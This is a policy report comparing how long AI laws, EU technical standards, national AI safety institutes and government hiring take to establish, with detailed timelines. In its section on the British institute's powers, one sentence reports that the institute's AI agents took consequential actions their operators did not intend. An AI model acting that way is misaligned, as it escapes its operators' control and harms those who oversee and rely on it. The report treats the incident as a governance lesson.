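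Six weeks before that date, Colorado repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 26-189. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the new law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). That deadline falls 32 months after the original bill was introduced, and nobody ever had to comply with the original Act. Colorado passed the Act before settling its disagreements and spent the next two years on them, whereas California had most of its argument over SB 1047, before it had enacted a law.

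### The executive order of October 2023

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government, and it needs no vote in Congress. Biden's order on AI took at least three months to prepare, since the White House had said in July 2023 that it was drafting one. The order gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, most with deadlines of a year or less.

Agencies finished many of the tasks on or just before the deadline. On day 86, four days early, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot scheme to give researchers computing power. The White House budget office issued rules for the government's own use of AI on day 150, and NIST, the federal standards agency, published guidance on the risks of generative AI on day 270, both on the day they were due. The new testing centre also dates from this period. On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced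 that agencies had completed every task on schedule.

The White House itself judged whether those tasks were complete, and one that it counted as complete still left much to do. Biden had given the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the Act to compel such reports. But a lasting requirement, with set thresholds and quarterly deadlines, needed a regulation, which the department did not propose until September.

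Most of the tasks that agencies finished on time involved writing guidance, starting programmes or instructing other parts of government. Imposing a binding duty on private companies required federal rulemaking.

### The unfinished reporting rule

The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) explains that an agency may have to do much of the same analysis and review twice, once for the proposed rule and once for the final one. Each White House review of a significant rule can take up to 90 days.

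The 16 rules that GAO followed through this process took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. GAO chose the rules at random from a handful of agencies and warned that they were not representative of all federal rules. The average also leaves out some of the early work, which officials said could be a major part of the total time.

Other estimates of how long rules take vary widely. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years from their first appearance on the government's agenda. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a median of 13 months and argues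 that long delays are specific to certain agencies. Its median includes some rules that agencies issued almost instantly.

The Commerce Department had less than 15 months between the order and Trump's inauguration. The table applies each of these durations to the department's reporting rule, counting from the order.

| Typical duration | Source | Finish date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | Cato Institute | November 2024 |
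| 2.5 years | Public Citizen | April 2026 |
| 4 years | GAO, 16 rules | October 2027 |
| More than 7 years | GAO, workplace standards | After October 2030 |

Only the first would have been soon enough. The workplace standards are a poor comparison, because requiring companies to provide information takes less evidence than requiring them to redesign a factory. The department was moving fairly quickly. It published its proposal in month 10 and closed the comment period in month 11, which left three months to write the final version. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the rule went no further.

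The department could have tried to save time by making the rule binding before taking comments. Agencies may do this when they have "good cause", such as a public health emergency, and GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that they cited good cause for about 71% of the major rules they issued this way. In January 2025, the department used a different exemption to issue, without prior comment, a rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of that rule, the new administration announced that it would rescind it.

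### Speed and durability

Some of the order's results outlasted it. NIST's guidance remained available, and the testing centre continued under other names. Trump's budget office replaced the rules on government use of AI in April 2025 but kept the requirement for each agency to have a chief AI officer and the extra checks on high-impact uses. The reporting duty was easier to drop because it was only a proposed rule. If the department had finished it, the new administration would have had to go through rulemaking again or ask Congress to cancel it.

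The procedures that slow a rule down therefore also protect it. Experts and officials told GAO that workplace standards take so long partly because courts examine them strictly, so the agency has to gather evidence that will survive a lawsuit. But at the average pace GAO found, about four years per rule, a president who ordered a rule on the first day in office would get it around the end of the term.

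A state statute is harder to undo than an executive order because a new governor cannot revoke it alone, but not every statute is durable. Colorado's AI Act lasted 23 months without ever taking effect, while Biden's executive order on AI lasted 14 months and produced results throughout.

State laws can also lose their force if Congress overrides them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, because a president cannot cancel them by order. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

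More recent drafts in Congress would replace state laws with federal ones. A draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes these as laws "targeting the development of AI models", which would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, a stronger check than either state has. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

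Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft Senate bill from September would override state AI laws but give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, a power SB 1047's supporters failed to get for California.

Congress has passed neither draft, and the Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects states to keep their different laws after this change in control but thinks the change could lead to a federal standard.

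## Technical standards for the EU AI Act

In May 2023 the European Commission asked for technical standards on ten subjects, so that companies would know how to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. More than 42 months later, companies have a usable standard on one of the ten. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed those rules.

### What a standard adds to the law

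Article 10 of the Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't tell from this how many older applicants its data should include. One of the draft standards is supposed to provide the measurements that Article 10 lacks.

Since 1985, EU legislators have set the "essential requirements" in law and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Legislators therefore don't have to negotiate over test methods, and engineers can update the detail without a new law. But a law can then be in force for years before anyone has worked out exactly how to comply.

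Following a standard is voluntary, but companies that do so are presumed to comply, which the European Commission says shifts the burden of proof onto the authorities. According to Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, a company without a standard to follow has to build its own case, which is more complex and expensive. The maker of a biometric system also loses the right to assess itself, and has to bring in an outside body, if there are no harmonised standards or official substitutes to apply.

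### From request to citation

1. Request. The Commission lists the subjects and sets a deadline. It sent this request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, which could have refused it.
2. Drafting. JTC 21, a joint committee that the two organisations set up in June 2021, divides the subjects among working groups. Experts join through the standards body of their own country.
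3. Public enquiry. For about 12 weeks, anyone in a member country can comment on the draft, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. Formal vote. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote again, normally over eight weeks.
5. Publication. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard with an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law.
6. Review. The Commission checks that following the standard really would satisfy the law.
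7. Citation. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins.

Only the standard on quality management has completed the process. The table counts complete months from the request of 22 May 2023.

| Event | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline for all ten subjects | 30 April 2025 | 23 |
| Replacement request | 23 June 2025 | 25 |
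| Second deadline | 31 August 2025 | 27 |
| Working group agrees on quality-management draft | 14 October 2025 | 28 |
| Enquiry on it opens | 30 October 2025 | 29 |
| Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 32 |
| Adoption as EN 18286 | 12 July 2026 | 37 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | 40 |

The date on which the enquiry opened comes from Longterm Wiki, and the dates of adoption and citation from Digital Policy Alert.

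The second deadline was already impossible to meet when the Commission set it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The Commission took nine months to replace the request and then allowed 69 days for all ten subjects. No draft had reached public enquiry by then, and the enquiry on the quality-management standard alone later lasted 84 days.

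### The unfinished standards

EN 18286 describes how an AI provider should organise itself, including who is responsible for what, which documents it keeps and how it controls a system throughout its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that follows EN 18286 can still lack a standard for how accurate its product must be or how well it must resist hackers.

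All the other standards were still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. Most of the reference numbers below for draft standards come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
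| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Record keeping (logging) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | Several, including prEN 18281 on computer vision | Draft |
| Robustness | Planned with accuracy in late 2025 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Draft |
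| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

JTC 21's own forecasts, published in a newsletter that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for the committee, have been too optimistic. In April 2025 ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) forecast that drafts would enter public consultation one after another that summer, but the first did so at the end of October. In December 2025 ETUC expected the enquiry on a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight to start on 23 January 2026. By July 2026 the committee had split that draft into three and had not finished any of them.

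### Why the standards are late

JTC 21 works by consensus, which in standards bodies means that no important group maintains a serious objection, so a determined minority can hold up a draft. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, representing companies, consumers, trade unions and others. The working group on risk management was then reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft.

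Many of the experts had never written a standard before, which JTC 21 listed among its difficulties when it briefed national officials in September 2025 (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. CEN and CENELEC don't pay most of the experts, who have to fit the work around other jobs. StandICT, an EU-backed scheme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts working on digital standards of all kinds, an average of roughly €8,000 each.

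Smith also points out that the Commission wanted standards in new areas with no existing state of the art. Where international standards did exist, they didn't always fit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps an organisation to manage its AI, but the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so JTC 21 had to write EN 18286. In 2024 the committee also turned down joint development with the international bodies for two key standards, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Working alone makes it easier to fit the standards to European law, but the committee gave up a chance to share the work.

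The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the Act entered into force, so that standards writers could work while legislators negotiated. It then had to revise the request to match the final text. The early start probably still saved time, because EN 18286 was not ready for use until 26 months after the Act entered into force, and most of the other standards need longer.

The Commission's checks have also added work. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the Commission has since supervised their drafting more closely. In the autumn of 2025 the cybersecurity group thought its text was nearly ready for public enquiry and sent it to the Commission for a preview. The Commission found enough problems that the group began what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The early check may have prevented a longer delay, because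 if the Commission had found the problems after publication, companies would have had a standard that gave them no presumption of compliance.

### The shortcut of October 2025

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from taking on new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later they adopted two exceptional measures, which ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes.

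- If the vote in the public enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the draft without a formal vote.
- Small groups of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then show them to the working groups for final comments.

Some committee members objected to the measures, which weaken consensus in at least two ways. First, most members of a working group can only comment on a text that a few colleagues have written. Second, skipping the formal vote means that comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the next version of the standard, so companies may have to follow a text whose faults experts have already pointed out.

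CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* replies that the working groups still see every draft, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that the measures are temporary. JTC 21 would begin preparing the next version immediately after publication. The committee's chair also took the members' concerns into account when drawing up a plan for applying the measures. The reply is reasonable on openness but less so on consensus, because being able to comment on a text gives members less power than being able to block it.

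The gain in speed is hard to see so far. The boards had made optional a formal vote that normally takes only two months, yet EN 18286 was adopted almost six months after its enquiry closed. The delayed standards were meant to be available by the last quarter of 2026, which ends this month.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the standards work, and wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity, though one it monitors. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided at least partly with the critics, judging by the title of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Publishing names and minutes need not take long, but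 it would probably take a long time to give more groups an effective say.

### The Code of Practice took nine months

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models. Their developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice, which was much quicker to write.

The AI Office held the opening meeting for the general-purpose AI code of practice on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, drafted the code. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, nine months after the opening meeting and ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

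The Code was written faster than JTC 21's standards despite having more participants, so the number of participants can't be the main reason for JTC 21's slowness. The Code's chairs could overrule objections and did not need 27 countries to vote on the result. They also wrote for a small number of developers, whereas the high-risk standards have to work for companies selling anything from recruitment software to lifts.

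Following the Code helps companies show that they comply with the Act, but only a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of compliance. The Code also leaves a good deal open to interpretation. One of its commitments requires developers of the most powerful models to decide who is responsible for managing risk. Fifteen months after the Code's publication, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still interpreting this commitment, and offered companies a checklist.

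A government that needs guidance within a year could copy the Code's method. Companies could follow the resulting document, but it would settle fewer disputes about whether they had obeyed the law.

### How long standards normally take

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. EN 18286 took 37 months, which is about average. The Commission had allowed 23 months for it and for standards on nine other subjects, most of them harder.

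| Document | Months from start to publication |
|---|---|
| Code of Practice | 9 |
| First standard for the Cyber Resilience Act | 21 |
| Cybersecurity standards for radio equipment (EN 18031) | About 24 |
| Typical ISO standard | About 36 |
| EN 18286 | 37 |
| Standards on the other nine AI Act subjects | More than 42, unfinished |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, such as routers and phone apps. The Commission requested standards for it in February 2025, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The standard's drafters had a finished law and decades of work on computer security to draw on, which supports the view that the novelty of the subject slowed the AI standards.

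The radio equipment standards took less time than EN 18286 but were still late, and the EU also postponed the radio equipment rules by a year. Smith describes worse delays, including a cement standard whose revision has taken more than a decade. The EU could therefore have expected its AI standards to be late.

Little time is left to finish the standards, even for the postponed rules. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a standard has to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the stand-alone high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027. Even then, companies would have no time to implement it first. Standards needed only for products have until about the middle of August 2027 to enter enquiry.

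The Commission proposed a faster system for developing standards in October 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). If the proposal takes 20 months, the recent average for EU laws, it will pass in June 2028, six months after the stand-alone rules apply.

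## National AI safety institutes: the British case and later ones

Britain announced a government AI taskforce in April 2023, and by February 2024 its staff were testing models that companies had not yet released. This required no new law or technical standard. Several countries have since opened institutes in less time, though some did so mostly by giving existing government staff a new title.

### From taskforce to institute

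The table counts complete months from the announcement on 24 April 2023.

| Step | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million taskforce announced | 24 April 2023 | 0 |
| Chair appointed | 18 June 2023 | 1 |
| First progress report | 7 September 2023 | 4 |
| Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | 6 |
| Pre-deployment testing under way | By 5 February 2024 | 9 |
| 16 models evaluated | November 2024 | 18 |
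| Renamed the AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 | 21 |
| Extra £120 million announced | 24 October 2026 | 42 |
| Basis in statute | Not yet | More than 43 |

Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. At first they also wanted it to help the country build and adopt large AI models, but under its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, it concentrated on evaluating the risks of the most advanced models.

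The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its first report as the product of 11 weeks' work "from a standing start", counting from Hogarth's arrival in June. The report came 19 weeks after the funding was announced. By then the taskforce had an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It also had a research director, a first group of researchers, and promises of access from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, but no test results to publish.

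In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Nine companies agreed there to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also turned the taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute. Testing of unreleased models had begun by 5 February 2024, three months after the institute was created and nine months after the taskforce was. The nine-month figure is the better measure of lead time, because the institute inherited the taskforce's staff, money and contacts. It is also the fairer comparison with the American centre, which took 12 months from its announcement to its first joint test.

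The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year* by Ilott and Leung, who were then its director and chief technology officer. The institute also tests models that are already public, so 16 is not the number it tested before release.

### Legal position and money

The taskforce followed the government's ordinary rules, though it called itself a start-up inside government. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose most senior official answered for its spending, and the Treasury controlled that spending as usual. The institute inherited this position and still has no statute or legal powers.

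Ministers have promised to give the institute a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung called this critical to giving the institute "the power and independence" it needed. Two years later the government has not introduced a bill to do this. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. They had not used the power by October.

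A government can easily move a body that has no statutory basis. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department in July 2026. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it under DSIT. Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute, moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

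The American centre lost directors and stopped publishing in similar circumstances. The British institute has so far outlasted two prime ministers and a change of governing party, and its budget is growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million, more than the taskforce's founding budget, to pay for testing new systems and developing technical standards. Support from both main parties has protected the institute as a statute might have. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, told MPs in November that the Conservative Sunak deserved credit for founding it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A future government could still close the institute without a vote in Parliament.

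### Whether a body without powers is enough

The institute's early access to models depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as became clear in the autumn of 2026, on the American government. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) says that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports,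 so the interruption may have been longer.

A statute might not have prevented this. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would work well against a company that had just lost interest in cooperating. But in September the companies would have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government. They might have complied with the request and released the model late in Britain.

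The case for powers to act on what the testers find is stronger. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but cannot force it to. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when the public testers and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

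People who want stronger powers disagree about who should hold them. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the safety institute into an independent regulator that enforces safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute also wants the safety institute to be independent of ministers, but argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that regulating would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new oversight body "with teeth", according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

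The argument against combining testing and regulation depends mainly on whether companies would be less open with testers who could punish them. They have an obvious reason to be. Separating the two jobs only partly solves this, because companies would still worry about what the testers passed to the regulator. The American bill to put the centre into law would forbid regulators to use what a company tells the testers. That protects openness, but it also prevents regulators from acting on what the testers learn from companies. The EU gave the AI Office both jobs. If companies cooperate with it about as fully as they do with the British institute, the argument against combining them will look weak.

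The institute has also had a safety failure. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the institute was among the organisations whose AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It handled the incident properly, but a testing body that can cause the kind of accident it studies probably needs outside supervision, particularly if it gains powers over others.

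The government has not settled the matter. In September Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In an October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors for thousands of mills because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports building expertise early, but the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while the institute has no legal right of access to models.

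Advice alone can still have a large effect. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said his call for international limits had come partly from the institute. However, he still asked the companies only for voluntary cooperation.

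### What made Britain quick

Doing without a statute probably saved the most time. General AI laws have taken from three months to more than four years, and a British one would have had to compete for time in Parliament. Almost any government can set up an institute without a statute, but the institute will lack powers and protection when it later needs them.

Other governments can just as easily place an institute inside an existing department. The British taskforce could employ staff through DSIT, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants, and the American centre could do the same through NIST.

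Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce's director came from the prime minister's private office. Any country can copy this structure, but it helps only if the head of government cares about the subject. Sunak did, and officials elsewhere in government knew it.

The government set aside the £100 million before the taskforce had a chair, so Hogarth could make offers and sign contracts without first bidding for a budget. Few countries will match that sum, but a smaller amount reserved for several years would bring much of the same benefit, since the delay comes from having to request funding.

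Outside partners supplied methods that the taskforce had not had time to develop. ARC Evals, an American non-profit, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release, and Trail of Bits, a security company, led work on cyber risks. The institute had more than 20 partners by February 2024. A government starting now has an advantage that Britain lacked, because it can use Inspect, the testing software that the institute has released publicly. But there are few specialist partners, and they would struggle to help a dozen governments at once.

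The summit was the hardest of these advantages to reproduce. The taskforce needed something to show world leaders on 1 November 2023, eight weeks after its first report, and its demonstrations opened the meeting. The summit also gave companies a public occasion to promise access. Later hosts faced a weaker deadline. South Korea held the second summit in May 2024 and promised an institute there, which opened six months later. France announced its institute ten days before the Paris summit of February 2025. Summits reliably lead to announcements, but Britain had already been hiring for months before its summit.

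Britain was also lucky that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. As a result, people with the right experience already lived there, and the government did not have to persuade them to move from abroad.

### Seven later institutes

| Country | Announced | Opened | Who does the work | Early published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | Secretariat in a government IT agency | Comparison of Japanese and American guidance, April 2024 |
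| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Government office and researchers it funds | Joint test of AI agents, July 2025 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | Existing university centre | Joint test with Britain and the US, November 2024 |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | Unit in a state research institute; about 30 staff planned | Joint test of AI agents, July 2025 |
| India | January 2025 | No single opening | Network of universities and other bodies | Unclear |
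| France | January 2025 | January 2025 | Staff of four existing public bodies | Joint test of AI agents, July 2025 |
| Australia | November 2025 | Planned for early 2026 | Unit in the industry department | Joint test of AI agents, July 2025, before the institute existed |

The time from announcement to opening ranges from zero to seven months, mostly reflecting the kind of body each government chose. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, which had been doing research at Nanyang Technological University since 2022. France linked four public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency, without creating a new legal entity. Both institutes therefore counted as open on the day they were announced. South Korea and Canada set up new bodies, which took six or seven months. These differences also make headcounts hard to compare, because France and India rely on staff employed by other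 organisations.

An institute can open well before its work is far along, as Japan's did. It opened less than two months after the prime minister announced it, but published its guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024, seven months after the opening. The guide explains what an evaluator should look for, which is useful preparation for testing a model but much easier than running the tests.

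Australia, by contrast, had some of the capacity before it had an institute. Its officials took part in an international test of AI agents in July 2025, four months before the government announced the institute.

A joint test is only modest evidence of an institute's capacity. Singapore's November 2024 test with Britain and the United States used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Taking part shows that an institute has people who can run an evaluation, but not that a developer would give them an unreleased model. That access is harder to obtain, and Britain had secured it by month nine.

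South Korea is the exception on legal status because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for its institute. The institute had already been open for 13 months when the Act took effect, so a government can open an institute first and legislate afterwards, as Britain said it would do.

### The international network

In November 2024 Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalent institutes in the international network, which was about to hold its first meeting in San Francisco. Four of the ten members had not yet opened an institute. South Korea's opened a week after the meeting, France announced its own two months later, Australia took another year, and Kenya had none. Canada's was eight days old, and the EU's member was the AI Office. India, which has since announced an institute, is not among the ten. Membership shows that a government wants to cooperate on testing, so the list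 is a poor guide to how many countries can do the testing.

The network's main practical product has been joint tests, in which members run the same evaluation and compare results. Some pairs of countries work together more closely. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to make their testing "interoperable", and had run several exercises together by that November. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety institutes" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

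A small country may get expertise faster by borrowing it from another government than by developing its own. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would open its institute's expertise to other governments. A country that accepted could have competent advice on a new model within weeks, rather than the nine months Britain needed. It would also depend on the same voluntary access as the British testers, and on the American government's willingness to let those testers see the model first.

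## Hiring technical experts into government

The American and British governments each take about 100 days, on average, to fill a civil service post. That is short compared with the years that laws and standards take, but it doesn't measure how long a government needs to assemble a team that understands advanced AI. The British institute went from one specialist to about 90 in 26 months. The EU's AI Office named its lead scientific adviser about 19 months after applications for the post closed.

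### How long one hire takes

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, wants agencies to fill a post within 80 days. The table groups the steps in OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap*.

| Step | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| Approve the post and define the job | 8 |
| Advertise and take applications | 12 |
| Assess applicants and agree a provisional offer | 34 |
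| Begin the security check | 10 |
| Make the final offer and bring the recruit in | 16 |

US federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). The average was about 97 days in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*, and it rose even though OPM was trying to reduce it. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* counts the days from when a manager confirms the need for a recruit to the recruit's first day at work.

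Agencies overrun OPM's hiring plan by 21 days, and 20 of those days come after the candidate accepts the offer. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) splits the 101 days it takes to hire someone into 55 days up to an accepted offer and 46 days from then to the first day of work. OPM's plan allows 54 days and 26 days for these stages.

Security checks are one reason hiring can be slow. In early 2024, an initial "secret" clearance took an average of 87 days and a "top secret" clearance 174 days, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Someone who needed top secret clearance before starting, as a tester of weapons-related risks might, would start about seven and a half months after the manager asked for a recruit.

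In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) gives an average hiring time of 100 days from the job advertisement, which excludes the time needed to get the post approved. A minister's answer to Parliament a year later, *Civil Servants* (Gould, 2024), gives much lower figures. Median times ranged from 25 to 69 days across 17 departments for posts below the senior grades, and from 20 to 70 days for senior posts.

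Hiring probably did not speed up that much. The government said the average had fallen by about 12% in the autumn of 2023, according to Civil Service World's *NAO*, which would bring 100 days down only to 88. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the time was measured. A few very slow cases raise an average but hardly affect a median, and Gould did not say which events marked the start and end of the count. Departments have only recently adopted common measures of recruitment time, according to Civil Service World's *Purpose, platforms and people*.

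The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications in July 2026 for about 40 contract posts at the EU's AI Office, to be submitted by 8 September. The posts will become available during 2027 if the budget allows, so successful applicants will start roughly four to 16 months after the deadline. The Commission keeps the applications in a database and searches it whenever a post opens. The best matches may then have to take a computer-based test and attend an interview, and passing the test does not guarantee a job.

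The American and British averages start from the decision to hire, so they exclude the wait for a budget, which may be the longest step for a new institution.

### How many people the AI Office has

In May 2024 the Commission planned an AI Office of 140 people, Euronews (2024) reported. It still had to recruit about 80 of them, and the rest already worked on AI for the Commission. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and hoped to add another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In mid-2026 it had "more than 140", including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

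The office therefore took about two years to reach its planned size. It grew by around four people a month until autumn 2025 and by fewer than two a month after that.

Press reports gave several smaller staff counts when the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. These counts differ because they cover different parts of the office. Much of the office funds research or promotes the use of AI, while two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, do most of the supervision of companies. Together these two units had 71 people, about half the total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

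Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that 36 people work in the unit that polices frontier models. This is presumably the safety unit, which would leave 35 people in compliance. Virkkunen gives a slightly higher figure of "over 40" for the same unit. A few people may have left between the two counts, or hers may include staff on loan from elsewhere. A New York Times report from late September, which Uuk summarises, gives a figure of about 40.

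*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people", as if they were about to start work. These are almost certainly the 40 or so posts that the Commission had just advertised for 2027. Adding 38 to 140 to get a staff of 178 in August 2026 would therefore count people who had not yet been chosen.

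If the Commission fills all the new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Both want stricter enforcement, and there is no established method for estimating how many people the job needs.

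### The vacant post of scientific adviser

The AI Office opened without a lead scientific adviser or a head of its safety unit. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported on 17 June that these were the only senior posts still empty, and that no announcement was likely before the summer.

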